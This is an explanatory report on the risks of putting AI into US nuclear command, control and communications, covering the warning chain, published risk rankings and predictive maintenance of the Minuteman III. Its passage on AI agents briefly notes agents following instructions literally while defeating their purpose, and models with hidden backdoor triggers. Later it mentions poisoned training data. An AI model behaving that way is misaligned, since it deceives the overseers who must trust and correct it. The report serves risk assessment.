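# AI in nuclear command, control and communications: assessing the risk function by function

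## What nuclear command, control and communications does, and which kinds of AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, command posts, procedures and people through which a state's leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold the order. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. The United States publishes by far the most about its own, so the doctrine, systems and numbers below are American unless another country is named.

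NC3 has used computers since the 1950s, but programs now available can learn from data, write text, or act over several steps with little supervision. Whether a given program belongs in NC3 depends on what it does and which part of the system would rely on it.

### Authority, means, and a requirement with two halves

American doctrine separates authority from equipment. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations, through established command lines. NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that let the president do so. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means.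 (He is a retired Air Force lieutenant general.)

This distinction matters when somebody proposes to add software. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's agreement in November 2024 that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons was about NC2. A model that sorts radar returns is part of the means. It doesn't affect the president's authority, but it can change what the president believes when exercising it.

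Everything in the system has to meet the always/never requirement: nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the first half positive control and the second negative control. The two are in tension, and engineers have built hardware for each. For positive control, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the Emergency Rocket Communications System of 1961. This was a missile that would have broadcast launch orders from above if leaders could no longer send them from the ground. Permissive action links serve negative control. They are electronic locks that keep a weapon from arming without the right code, and Hays points out that their designers meant them to slow things down.

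A change that helps one half can hurt the other. If engineers tighten a filter that rejects suspicious messages to launch crews, it will stop more forgeries but may also stop a genuine order.

### The five functions

US doctrine divides the work into five functions:

- **Force management** is the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces.
- **Planning** is the writing and revising of plans for nuclear use, in peacetime or during a crisis.
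- **Situation monitoring** is the collection and assessment of information about friendly and foreign forces, possible targets and world events. Missile warning belongs here, and so does a good deal of intelligence work.
- **Decision-making** is the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using nuclear weapons.
- **Force direction** is the carrying out of the decision: getting an order to the forces to launch, to stop, or to disable weapons, and preventing any use without an order.

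A node is a function, or one subsystem within it, where somebody could install AI. The official lists of functions do not match exactly. The Department of Defense attaches the five functions to NC3, Shanahan attaches them to NC2, and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Hays quotes, divides the same work slightly differently. These differences are minor and matter less than Cortino and Murphy's warning that the functions blur together in a crisis, when the same few people are monitoring, planning and deciding at once.

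### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

If another country fired intercontinental ballistic missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England would then track the missiles as they coasted through space. The system deliberately uses two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, a practice called dual phenomenology. Reflected sunlight may cause a false reading on an infrared sensor, but it is unlikely to cause one on a radar at the same moment.

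The Department of Defense breaks what happens next into four steps. Surveillance is the detecting and reporting that the sensors have just done. Correlation combines their data with intelligence. In the warning step, staff watch automated displays and hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the information is valid. In the assessment step, the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, combines the sensor data with personal judgement and says how likely it is that North America is under attack. (For areas outside North America, the commander of US Strategic Command, or STRATCOM, validates the warning.)

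That assessment goes by emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hays describes a series of these calls, which first weigh the initial warning data, then coordinate a response, and finally oversee the sending of orders. A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase of war plans and secure communications equipment. To order a strike, the president proves his identity with codes from a card and picks either a prepared option or one that STRATCOM has adapted to the crisis. He can also wait, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or after the whole attack had landed.

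All of this must happen within 15 to 30 minutes in an intercontinental attack, by Hays's figures, and within a few minutes if the missiles come from a nearby submarine.

If the president orders a launch, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon works with STRATCOM to produce an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. It goes out simultaneously by radio, by satellite, and through E-6B aircraft, which trail long antennas to send very-low-frequency signals that can reach submarines underwater. E-4B aircraft stand by as flying command posts in case the ground centres are destroyed. Cortino and Murphy say at least one E-4B is in the air at all times, while the Pentagon handbook says one is ready to take off within minutes, which is the safer claim. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must confirm it independently before either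 can act on it. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot turn back after launch.

The sensor end of this chain is mostly automated. From the warning step onward, each step requires a person to judge or act.

### How large the system is

Counts of the parts of the American system range from about 200 to over 250, partly because people count different things. Shanahan puts the Air Force's holdings alone at over 100 systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop with 30 nuclear and AI specialists, gives over 200 "programs of record" in its summary of the discussion and over 250 programmes, sensors, capabilities and combinations of equipment in its background paper. Cortino and Murphy count over 250 "individual components", down to the receiving terminals aboard aircraft and submarines. A programme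 of record is an acquisition project with its own funding. One project can buy several kinds of component, so the lower and higher figures may well describe the same system.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short briefing for members of Congress, cited an estimate of 204 individual systems in May 2025. In August the Service changed the number to 250 in an otherwise identical sentence, without giving a reason, and the *Defense Primer* (2026) still uses 250. The change is not good evidence that 46 systems were added in three months.

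NC3 has no clear boundary. Some of the warning radars also serve missile defence, and the satellites that would carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional traffic. Intelligence tools, conventional sensors and ordinary military networks are outside NC3, but their output can still reach nuclear decision-makers. Specialists call these adjacent systems, and Shanahan thinks that even the fullest official descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of them. Cost gives a better sense of NC3's scale than counts of its systems do. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

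### Four kinds of software and how each goes wrong

**Rule-based software** follows conditions that people wrote. For example, it might flag a launch if a heat source is brighter than a set threshold and moves in a certain way. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace a bad result to the rule that produced it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and rule-based software is the clearest example. It goes wrong when the people who wrote the rules failed to foresee a case, or when it receives the wrong data, as with the training tape that set off a false warning at NORAD in 1979.

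**Predictive models** classify, detect or forecast, and they learn to do so from examples rather than hand-written rules. To recognise missile launchers in satellite images, for example, a model is adjusted until its labels match those on a large set of training images. The Federation of American Scientists lists the standard weaknesses of such models. They need a great deal of data and often do badly when real conditions differ from the training data. An attacker can fool them with changes too small for a person to notice, or can corrupt the training data beforehand. Even experts often cannot explain a particular output. Training data is especially scarce in this field because there are no recordings of a large nuclear missile attack.

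**Generative models** produce new text, images, audio or code. Those that produce text are called language models, and they include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Generative models share the weaknesses of predictive models and can also confabulate, which means presenting false content as fact in the same fluent prose as everything else. A confabulation can be harder to check than a predictive model's label on a satellite photograph, because an analyst who doubts the label can look at the photograph. To check one doubtful sentence in a ten-page summary, the analyst has to go back to the sources, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

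**AI agents** build on generative models. They take several steps towards a goal and use tools, such as search or other programs, with little human direction. An agent can act on a confabulation before anybody reads it. Agents can also follow an instruction literally while defeating its purpose, and researchers have shown that a model can behave well until a hidden trigger switches it to harmful behaviour. Shanahan adds that it is much harder to enforce prohibitions on an agent than to give it a task.

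Real products mix these kinds, and predictive and generative models are getting harder to tell apart. Some writers call all four kinds "AI", while others use the term only for software that learns. This difference explains most of an apparent dispute about what is already inside NC3.

### Automation since the 1950s

The first automated warning systems were designed to detect bombers. In the mid-1950s the United States and Canada built the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations across the Arctic. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air defence network that began in the same decade, fed radar data into large computers. The computers calculated aircraft tracks in real time and passed guidance to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.

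By 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes, which left less time for warning, and the Arctic radars could not detect it. The United States responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which used giant radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. (Cortino and Murphy date its completion to 1961, Hays to 1967.) The radar returns were too cluttered for unaided operators to pick out a missile, so automated signal processing filtered them. From about 1970 the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program added another layer of warning. Their software distinguished missile plumes from background heat by the plumes' signature, which Hays regards as a forerunner of modern pattern recognition. A newer satellite series, the Space-Based Infrared System, began to replace them in 2011.

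Automation in these systems condensed large volumes of sensor data into something a person could judge, but did not come close to issuing launch orders. During the Cold War, the United States had NORAD assess attacks and a separate organisation, Strategic Air Command, carry out any response, to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, as Mishra and Reiner note at the start of their account. That record is little evidence that newer tools are safe, because most of it comes from rule-based software whose logic engineers could inspect line by line. It can't be assumed to apply to a model that learned its own criteria from data, even if the model does the same job.

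### What is publicly known of present use

Rule-based software in missile warning is the best-documented case. Mishra and Reiner describe how it identifies launches and trajectories from satellite and radar data, then passes the results to human operators for validation. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also said that AI was already in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signals processing. According to the workshop report, this is "classic" AI, meaning programmed rules, and the United States is probably exploring machine learning for some nodes. The participants were unsure whether anyone is considering generative models, and they thought that much of the American system was too old to run modern AI.

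Shanahan seems to contradict this. He wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence that any nuclear state" intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures.

Most of the conflict comes from the word. The workshop's participants were counting rule-based data fusion as AI. Shanahan gives no definition, but his article is about computer vision, language models and agents, and on that meaning decades-old signal processing does not qualify. (The Federation's own background paper uses "AI" in the narrower sense too, so both meanings appear in one document.)

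Changing the definition does not resolve all of the conflict, though. NORAD uses a tool called Pathfinder, which fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Mishra and Reiner class it as machine learning and connect it with nuclear early warning. The public descriptions are not detailed enough to tell whether its output feeds the warnings that reach the president, which would mean learned software is already in the chain, or only helps NORAD watch the skies, which would make it an adjacent system. There is also the testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, who told the Senate in March 2025 of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". It is hard to read this as anything but an intention of some kind. Shanahan quotes a different part of the same testimony, so he presumably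 read this line and did not think it amounted to a plan for direct integration.

Shanahan's sentence is most defensible as a claim about the decision itself. Hays, writing four months later, also found that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. Shanahan's other claim, that AI is "all but certain" to enter adjacent systems, is easier to accept.

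Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, including on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. But the department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it had already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. The low priority of nuclear AI is less reassuring than it sounds, because the tools the Pentagon is adopting fastest are the kind whose output could reach a nuclear decision from outside NC3.

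### What secrecy hides

Systems used in US nuclear command go through certification, a formal process meant to ensure that they perform exactly as intended and add no error or ambiguity to the chain. According to Hays, the directives governing this process are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a machine-learning model could pass or whether one already has. Secrecy also limits the workshop's finding that no process or metrics existed for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. The meeting was unclassified, and its report qualifies the finding with the words "at least to the attendees".

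Much less is public about other nuclear-armed states, and the American chain is a poor guide to theirs. British prime ministers, for instance, write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if all communications fail, and there is no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. Shanahan believes that nuclear and conventional systems are even more entangled in some other countries than in the United States, which would make it harder to decide what counts as "inside NC3" there.

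The workshop's specialists had little public information on China and reasoned largely from the country's forces and doctrine. They thought Beijing might want AI in NC3 because it worries that its missiles might not survive a first strike. They also reported that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI. Participants feared that states with so little information would assume the worst, including that a rival had connected its early-warning systems directly to its launchers.

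## Rating the risk of an AI use: the questions to ask

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* urges STRATCOM and several other defence and nuclear agencies to write a standard method for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. Until they do, anyone judging a proposal must rely on the schemes that analysts have published since 2021. These schemes overlap considerably and together contain seven questions.

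The questions apply to a single use, so "AI in early warning" is too broad to rate. A proposal has to specify the kind of software, who will receive its output and what they will do with it. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Global Risk Program at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in a background paper for its February 2025 workshop that arguments about AI and nuclear weapons tend to be "theological" until people discuss particular applications, when they often find they agree.

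The risk of a language model depends on its use. Suppose a military uses the same model for two jobs. In one, it drafts a training exercise in which command-post staff respond to an invented crisis. In the other, it summarises satellite and radar reports during a live missile warning, for the officers who must say how likely an attack is.

### What happens if the output is wrong?

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department by the research organisation CNA, connects AI failures to three kinds of harm. Weapons might fail when a leader orders their use. They might detonate, or somebody might launch them, without a proper order. Or a leader might decide to escalate, perhaps because of false information.

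The always/never requirement forbids failed launches and unauthorised ones, but it does not cover a launch that a leader orders by mistake. If a president orders a strike because of a false warning, the order is still authorised, and a system that carries it out has worked as designed. Shanahan worries about this harm and warns that AI inside and outside NC3 may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on.

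The same component can fail in more than one way. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a biometric lock on a weapons store, which could shut out the authorised crew or let in an intruder.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists six conditions that make a use less risky, starting with low stakes. Another is that an independent mechanism can limit the damage if the software fails. A bad training exercise wastes a day or teaches something false that an instructor can later correct, but a bad summary of a live warning could help persuade a president that an attack is under way.

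### How quickly does an error take effect?

Participants in the February 2025 workshop worried more about output meant to support a rapid decision than about output that people can validate without time pressure. Lin makes the same distinction within targeting, where planners can examine a computer's suggestions carefully if they choose targets in advance but not if they choose them in real time.

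Timing is measured from when the output first changes something, which may be before anyone reads it. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a program that collects data on enemy air defences and feeds it to another program that plans bomber routes. If the air-defence data are wrong, the bomber gets a bad route and the mission may fail, even though the route planner worked correctly.

An AI tool can also change how long leaders have to decide. Some of the workshop's participants thought it would be useful if AI gave leaders more time. The group also discussed the possibility that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions, so that the time saved would be lost.

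An error in the live summary could reach the people assessing the attack within a minute or two, while an error in the exercise stays in a draft for a month.

### Is there ground truth?

Ground truth means real, checked outcomes that people can compare with a model's output. Lin points out that without it, nobody can tell that an output is bad. He thinks AI is much better suited to optimisation problems, where success is measurable, than to judging what an adversary intends.

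He also rates a proposal more favourably if companies already do something similar, because their experience provides data and measures of success. That condition is weak by itself, because companies commonly use language models to summarise documents, so it would favour the live summary as well as the exercise.

Nuclear operations provide little ground truth. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that data exist on what a ballistic missile launch looks like to a sensor, but there are few data on failures of warning systems, so developers would have to simulate these failures. McDonnell and colleagues add that most available data come from peacetime, when an act can mean something different from what it would mean in war. A model trained on such data might treat a massive cyberattack as grounds for a nuclear response,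 even in a war that had already killed thousands, where a cyberattack in place of a missile strike might be a step towards de-escalation.

Assessing the live summary means measuring both whether it matches the sensor reports and whether those reports are accurate. Engineers can test beforehand whether the summary matches the reports, using old false alarms and simulated attacks, but never a real attack. The exercise needs ground truth only for background facts, such as missile ranges and procedures, because the crisis is fictional.

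### Can a person check the output in the time available?

Governments usually promise a human in the loop, which is a lower standard than this question sets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) interviewed 32 experts and reported concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make the information that person sees unreliable. Lin describes an extreme case in which a fully automated chain ends in a confident recommendation to a national leader. This would technically keep a human in the loop, but the leader could judge the recommendation only by what the software supplied.

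The risk rating should depend on whether a particular person has the time and the original material to find a mistake. Even if they find one, automation bias may stop them from acting on it. Hruby and Miller doubt that a person could always notice an AI error, or work out an independent answer, in the few minutes available during early warning.

An instructor can spend a week checking every fact in a draft exercise, but watch officers would have only minutes to check a live summary against the sensor reports.

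### Would another channel reveal the error?

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, bases the degree of risk on three factors: the role of humans, how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and the balance between offence and defence. NC3's established protection against a single point of failure is dual phenomenology, which uses separate infrared and radar warnings.

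A second channel helps only if it is independent. Lin cites the 1979 false alarm, when somebody loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. A realistic tape contains, by definition, all the sensor data a real attack would produce. Lin concludes that an AI system combining every sensor feed would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Only somebody who could look beyond the sensor data would have known the alarm was false.

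Lin also asks whether people can still do the work competently if the AI fails or is unavailable. Having an off switch does not guarantee that they can. McDonnell and colleagues warn that staff who regularly rely on AI to gather and analyse data may lose the ability to do it themselves.

A radar operator can contradict the live summary if it arrives alongside the sensor displays and the voice conference, but if it replaces them, it becomes a single point of failure. The exercise has plenty of people to catch its mistakes, but the 1979 alarm shows that its risk is low only if realistic exercise data cannot reach the live system.

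### Can an adversary shape the input?

The live summary relies on satellites and radars that monitor the adversary's territory and missiles, so the adversary partly controls what they detect. Hruby and Miller describe how it might alter signals or images to hide a launch, and how a third country might fake an incoming attack as a diversion. The exercise draws on doctrine and instructors' notes, which an outsider would have to break into a network to change.

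Poisoned training data would affect both jobs, because they use the same model. Hruby and Miller note that this kind of tampering is often hard to detect until the model has made a mistake. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought hackers could get around the safeguards of supposedly secure models almost instantly.

### Is the output a measurement or newly generated content?

Generated text can contain claims that don't come from any sensor data, unlike a measurement such as a missile's track. The workshop's participants saw more risk in communications and intelligence once they considered the use of generative models there, because generated material could lead to wrong outcomes or sway human judgement.

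*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) also considers the kind of model, along with two other factors: whether the system sits inside NC3 or next to it, and how much human control and redundancy surround it. Saltini separates rule-based software and basic machine learning from deep learning, the technique behind language models, because their risks differ so much. A measurement from a deep-learning model isn't automatically safe, because, as Saltini points out, a vision model can also "see" an object that isn't there.

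Saltini suggests that confabulation, in which an AI system invents information, could help in training and war games by confronting staff with situations nobody had planned for. In a live summary, however, any invented information is a false report.

An accurate summary can still mislead through its wording. Wolfsthal compares a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who asks whether there is evidence that a nuclear attack is "likely". The software treats "likely" as a probability above 50 per cent and answers yes, and the leader concludes that the probability is higher than the software's estimate.

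### Combining the answers

Lin warns that his six conditions cannot be put on a single scale because they concern different things. He suggests counting how many a proposal meets, with a higher count being better. This is practical, but a count can hide a disastrous answer. The live summary could contribute to a nuclear war, but its count would make it look merely mediocre. It might meet two of the six conditions, because it has a commercial equivalent and staff could probably manage without it at first.

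It is safer to assess the consequences first and let them determine how good the other answers must be. The exercise then passes easily because its worst outcome is minor, even though nobody can measure whether a fictional crisis is "correct". The live summary would need strong answers to all the remaining questions, but most of the answers are weak. Testing the model more thoroughly would improve some of them, but it would not give the officers more time.

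The answers also depend on a state's forces and doctrine, which Lin argues any assessment of AI in nuclear command must consider. A false warning is most dangerous for a state whose missiles are vulnerable in their silos, since its leaders may feel they must launch the missiles before losing them. The same warning software would be less dangerous if the state gave up those missiles.

The seven questions are about what happens when a tool fails, but some tools raise nuclear risk because they work. A good result on the questions is therefore no evidence that rivals will react calmly. Lin's example is AI that helps a navy find an enemy's missile submarines, which could make a disarming first strike more tempting. The offence–defence factor in the CNAS report covers this kind of effect, and Hruby and Miller rate a use's effect on strategic stability separately from its risk. They suggest that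 if satellites and AI could reliably spot mobile missiles preparing to launch, countries with small arsenals might decide to launch on warning.

### How the published rankings compare

Five of the published schemes cover particular uses in enough detail to compare. CNAS and Saltini offer factors to weigh but do not rank the uses. The entries below paraphrase the originals, which do not share a scale.

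| Use | Federation of American Scientists workshop | Hays | Hruby and Miller | McDonnell and colleagues | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Low | Low | Not rated | Uncertain effect | Low |
| Training and war games | Promising, but risks poorly understood | Low (training simulators) | Manageable | Not rated | Not rated |
| Communications | Concern rises with generative models | Low for monitoring links, medium for automatic rerouting | Lowest | Could reduce risk | Not rated |
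| Early warning | Low with rule-based software | Low for checking sensors, high for automated threat assessment | Middle | Could reduce or increase risk | Depends on the case |
| Intelligence and sorting of information | Concern rises with generative models | Medium | Rated with advice to leaders | Not rated separately | High for judging intent |
| Planning and targeting | High | Medium | Manageable (planning) | Uncertain effect | Lower in advance, higher in real time |
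| Advice to leaders | High | High in fast-moving crises | Low to middle | Uncertain effect | High |
| Launch authority | Should be off limits | High | Highest | Could increase risk | Ruled out |

The sources agree at the two ends of the risk scale. The workshop, Hays and Lin all consider predictive maintenance low-risk. McDonnell and colleagues are the exception, listing "operations and maintenance" among improved capabilities whose effect depends on who uses them and for what. But this concerns what happens when the AI works, so it does not really contradict the others.

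Nobody in the table defends giving AI the authority to launch. Lin's claim that no serious proposal to do so has emerged is a little too strong. Hruby and Miller quote two American military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who recommended an AI system that would detect an attack and direct nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance.

The rankings differ on early warning, partly because they cover different software. Workshop participants had rule-based data fusion in mind, while Hays meant opaque or unverified models that drive launch-on-warning decisions.

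The disagreement over advice to leaders is harder to explain. Hruby and Miller call decision support relatively low-risk and probably stabilising in their summary, although they later say its risks need close attention. The workshop put it among the riskiest uses. The dates explain some of this difference. Hruby and Miller wrote in August 2021, before ChatGPT, and mostly discussed tools that combine battlefield data or calculate the effects of a strike. By 2025 the workshop's participants were also thinking about language models and agents. But Hruby and Miller also considered software that would predict the next several steps of a conflict, and they were more optimistic than the workshop about predicting an adversary's behaviour.

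There is a smaller disagreement over what could go wrong in communications. Hruby and Miller like the idea of using AI to reroute messages when an attack damages the network, because orders would still get through. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it might accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation. Both points are right, and a proposal for such a tool should have to answer Hays's objection.

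The workshop's high rating for planning and targeting deserves less weight than it seems to. According to its report, participants spent less time on targeting than on other uses, and the subject needs more discussion.

### What the rankings rest on

All of these rankings are expert judgement, and none uses measured failure rates for AI in NC3. The workshop brought 30 people together for one day, and its report describes areas of agreement without counting votes. McDonnell and colleagues reviewed the literature, described hypothetical AI-enabled nuclear forces around 2035, and discussed them with experts in two one-day workshops. Hruby and Miller say they hypothesised most of the uses they describe. Hays calls his three tiers "illustrative".

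The rankings are also not independent of one another. Hays cites both the CNA study and the workshop report, Lin cites the CNA study, and Wolfsthal's paper for the workshop cites Hruby on maintenance. Their agreement that maintenance is low-risk is therefore closer to one widely shared argument than to several separate findings. The argument is good, because a mistaken maintenance forecast usually does little harm and someone can inspect the part. For the uses in the middle of the table, experts have neither a shared argument nor the data needed for a probabilistic risk assessment, an engineer's estimate of how often a system will fail and with what result.

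## Assessing maintenance, logistics and training

Specialists are more willing to accept AI in force management than in any other function. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants in the February 2025 workshop thought AI might even improve nuclear surety, the military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control.

The case for the low-risk rating rests mostly on maintenance. If software predicts that a cooling pump in a missile silo will fail, nobody has to act within minutes, and a technician can check the forecast by opening the pump. An adversary would struggle to influence the pump's vibration, and a mistake usually causes nothing worse than a wasted trip or a broken pump. Training and supply share some of these features, but some other force management jobs do not.

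### How a forecast becomes an inspection

*Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, distinguishes three approaches to maintenance. Reactive maintenance is done after a part breaks. Preventive maintenance follows a schedule, such as replacing a tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance uses data on a part's history and present condition to estimate when it will need work.

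In a typical predictive system, sensors record data such as temperature and vibration, and engineers match the readings with records of past failures. A model learns which readings tended to come before a failure, then estimates the probability that a given part will fail within a set period. If the probability is above a threshold, the system prompts a technician to inspect the part. The inspection result goes back into the records, so engineers can correct the model. A lower threshold catches more failures but also sends technicians to inspect more parts that are sound.

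Much of predictive maintenance is ordinary statistics. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center lists two main methods, one based on reliability analysis and the other on sensor algorithms. Reliability forecasts made up about 80 per cent of the Air Force programme in 2019 because supply shortages had limited the use of sensor alerts (C4ISRNET, 2019). The service's established software predicts parts failures by assuming a probability distribution. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* compared this software with several machine-learning models, using data from A-10C attack aircraft. Anyone proposing "AI in maintenance" therefore needs to explain what the learned model would add to the existing forecasts.

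### A worked example

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 components will fail this quarter, and that a model catches 80 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound parts.

| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for inspection | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |

Only about one flag in four is correct, because sound parts far outnumber failing ones. GAO cites an airline that claims more than 95 per cent of its maintenance prompts are valid. To match that while still catching 16 failures, this model could not wrongly flag even one of the 980 sound parts.

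The 49 needless inspections waste time, and the waste is greater if technicians replace parts without checking them first. But the four missed failures matter more, because technicians will catch them only if scheduled maintenance continues and reaches the parts in time. Reducing routine checks on unflagged parts would make these failures easier to miss, although a planner could reasonably argue for doing so because an unflagged part has about a 0.4 per cent chance of failing, compared with 2 per cent for the whole group.

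### What military programmes have measured

The American services report some impressive results. According to GAO, sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Marine Corps reported 32 per cent less downtime for its amphibious assault vehicles after 18 months. The Air Force said it had eliminated 84 hours of unscheduled work on eight C-5 cargo aircraft, avoiding $1.2 million in costs. It also reported saving an estimated $5 million on ten B-1 bombers in two years.

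These are the services' own figures, and GAO found that most services had no specific measures for confirming them. Army officials said they lacked the historical data to show that predictive maintenance had caused any improvement in readiness. "Avoided" costs also depend on a guess about what would otherwise have broken. None of the figures shows what share of failures a model misses or how often it raises a false alarm, and a commander would need to know both.

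By January 2026 the Navy had set metrics and begun monitoring results, as GAO recommended, but the same recommendations to the Army and Air Force were still open. The Air Force had expected to finish its metrics by December 2025.

In an early Navy trial, a ship's crew ignored many of the system's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For a second trial, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. GAO's account does not separate the effect of the corrections from that of the coaching, and coaching can make people follow bad advice as well as good. A better measure would be how often the crew acted on correct prompts and rejected incorrect ones.

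None of these results comes from a nuclear missile. GAO's audit covered aircraft, ships, submarines and ground vehicles, and the B-1 no longer carries nuclear weapons. The Air Force is nevertheless extending the approach to its nuclear forces. BigDATAwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs* (2022) reported that Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, would use software from Virtualitics. The company has also announced a contract for maintaining the Minuteman III, the only American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in service.

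The Minuteman III is a harder case than a helicopter. The Air Force first deployed it in 1970 with a planned life of ten years, and it may have to serve until 2050 because its replacement, Sentinel, is delayed. According to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), officials believe this is feasible but do not know how well some electronics, such as resistors and capacitors, will last. A model trained on past failures has no examples of 80-year-old equipment. Some parts also do their main job only in flight, so test launches are an essential source of ground truth. In 2020 the secretary of defense allowed the Air Force to conduct fewer test launches to save parts.

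### When the low rating no longer holds

**Dropping scheduled checks** Officials told GAO that the services must not drop preventive maintenance critical to safety, and must be sure of the analysis before extending the interval between checks. But the savings from a model often come from fewer routine checks. An Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours of work in a year by adjusting tasks such as oil changes. The services also use maintenance hours to calculate how many people a unit needs, so a successful model can lead to staff cuts. The Army had to exempt the Hawaii unit from such cuts. A missile force could not easily reverse them, because fully training a maintainer takes about six years.

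For a nuclear system, it is safer to run the model alongside the existing maintenance schedule first and count the failures that only the schedule caught. Planners could then lengthen the maintenance intervals for parts whose failure would do little harm. A model may miss the same kind of fault in every missile, so four missed failures could be much more serious than four unrelated breakdowns.

**Reporting readiness.** Maintenance forecasts can reach nuclear decision-makers through situation monitoring, which the Federation of American Scientists explains includes telling leaders how ready their own forces are. In November 2024, General Cotton said AI could help him understand "the status of my forces" faster, in remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

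Readiness reports should list observed faults and predicted faults separately, with the date of the last physical check. In the worked example, counting all the model's flags as faults would give 65 bad components, when the true number is 20. Assuming that every unflagged part works would miss four failures. In a crisis, leaders who underestimated how many missiles were ready might feel more vulnerable than they were, and leaders who overestimated the number might choose a plan that could not work.

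The Air Force keeps key Minuteman III data in about 60 disconnected systems, some of them on local hard drives. In July 2026 it asked companies for an AI agent that could combine the data, including design drawings and maintenance records, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). The first phase would use controlled unclassified information, and secret data might be added later. The Air Force's notice gives the agent no role in launching or operating missiles.

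There is a good case for pooling maintenance records, because staff now spend many hours compiling data by hand, and scattered records make it hard to notice that the same part is wearing out at several bases. But the pooled records could also show an enemy which parts are failing and which have no spares. GAO left a table of specific maintenance risks out of its public report on the missile because the Department of Defense considered the table classified. A tool that pooled enough unclassified records might be able to reconstruct parts of that table. The Air Force should therefore classify the combined data by what they reveal together and limit what any one user can ask for.

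Force management also includes ordering nuclear forces to disperse or deploy. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center already advertises predicted equipment health as a way to "select/deploy the most reliable force package". Software can reasonably list the bombers least likely to break down, but if it can also send them to another base, its mistakes can affect more than maintenance.

If an AI tool moved bombers away from a base during a crisis because it predicted a shortage of spare parts, a rival might think the United States was preparing to attack. Large shipments of parts could also attract attention, since, as Mishra and Reiner note, scholars expect AI to analyse supply lines for signs of coming threats. A tool with the authority to move bombers needs a much higher risk rating than one that schedules inspections. The simplest safeguard is to give the tool no means of issuing a movement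 order, so that a commander has to decide and send the order separately.

### Manuals, documents, scenarios and old code

Generative models could also help with the paperwork and software that support the nuclear force. The main danger is confabulation, and how to detect it depends on the task.

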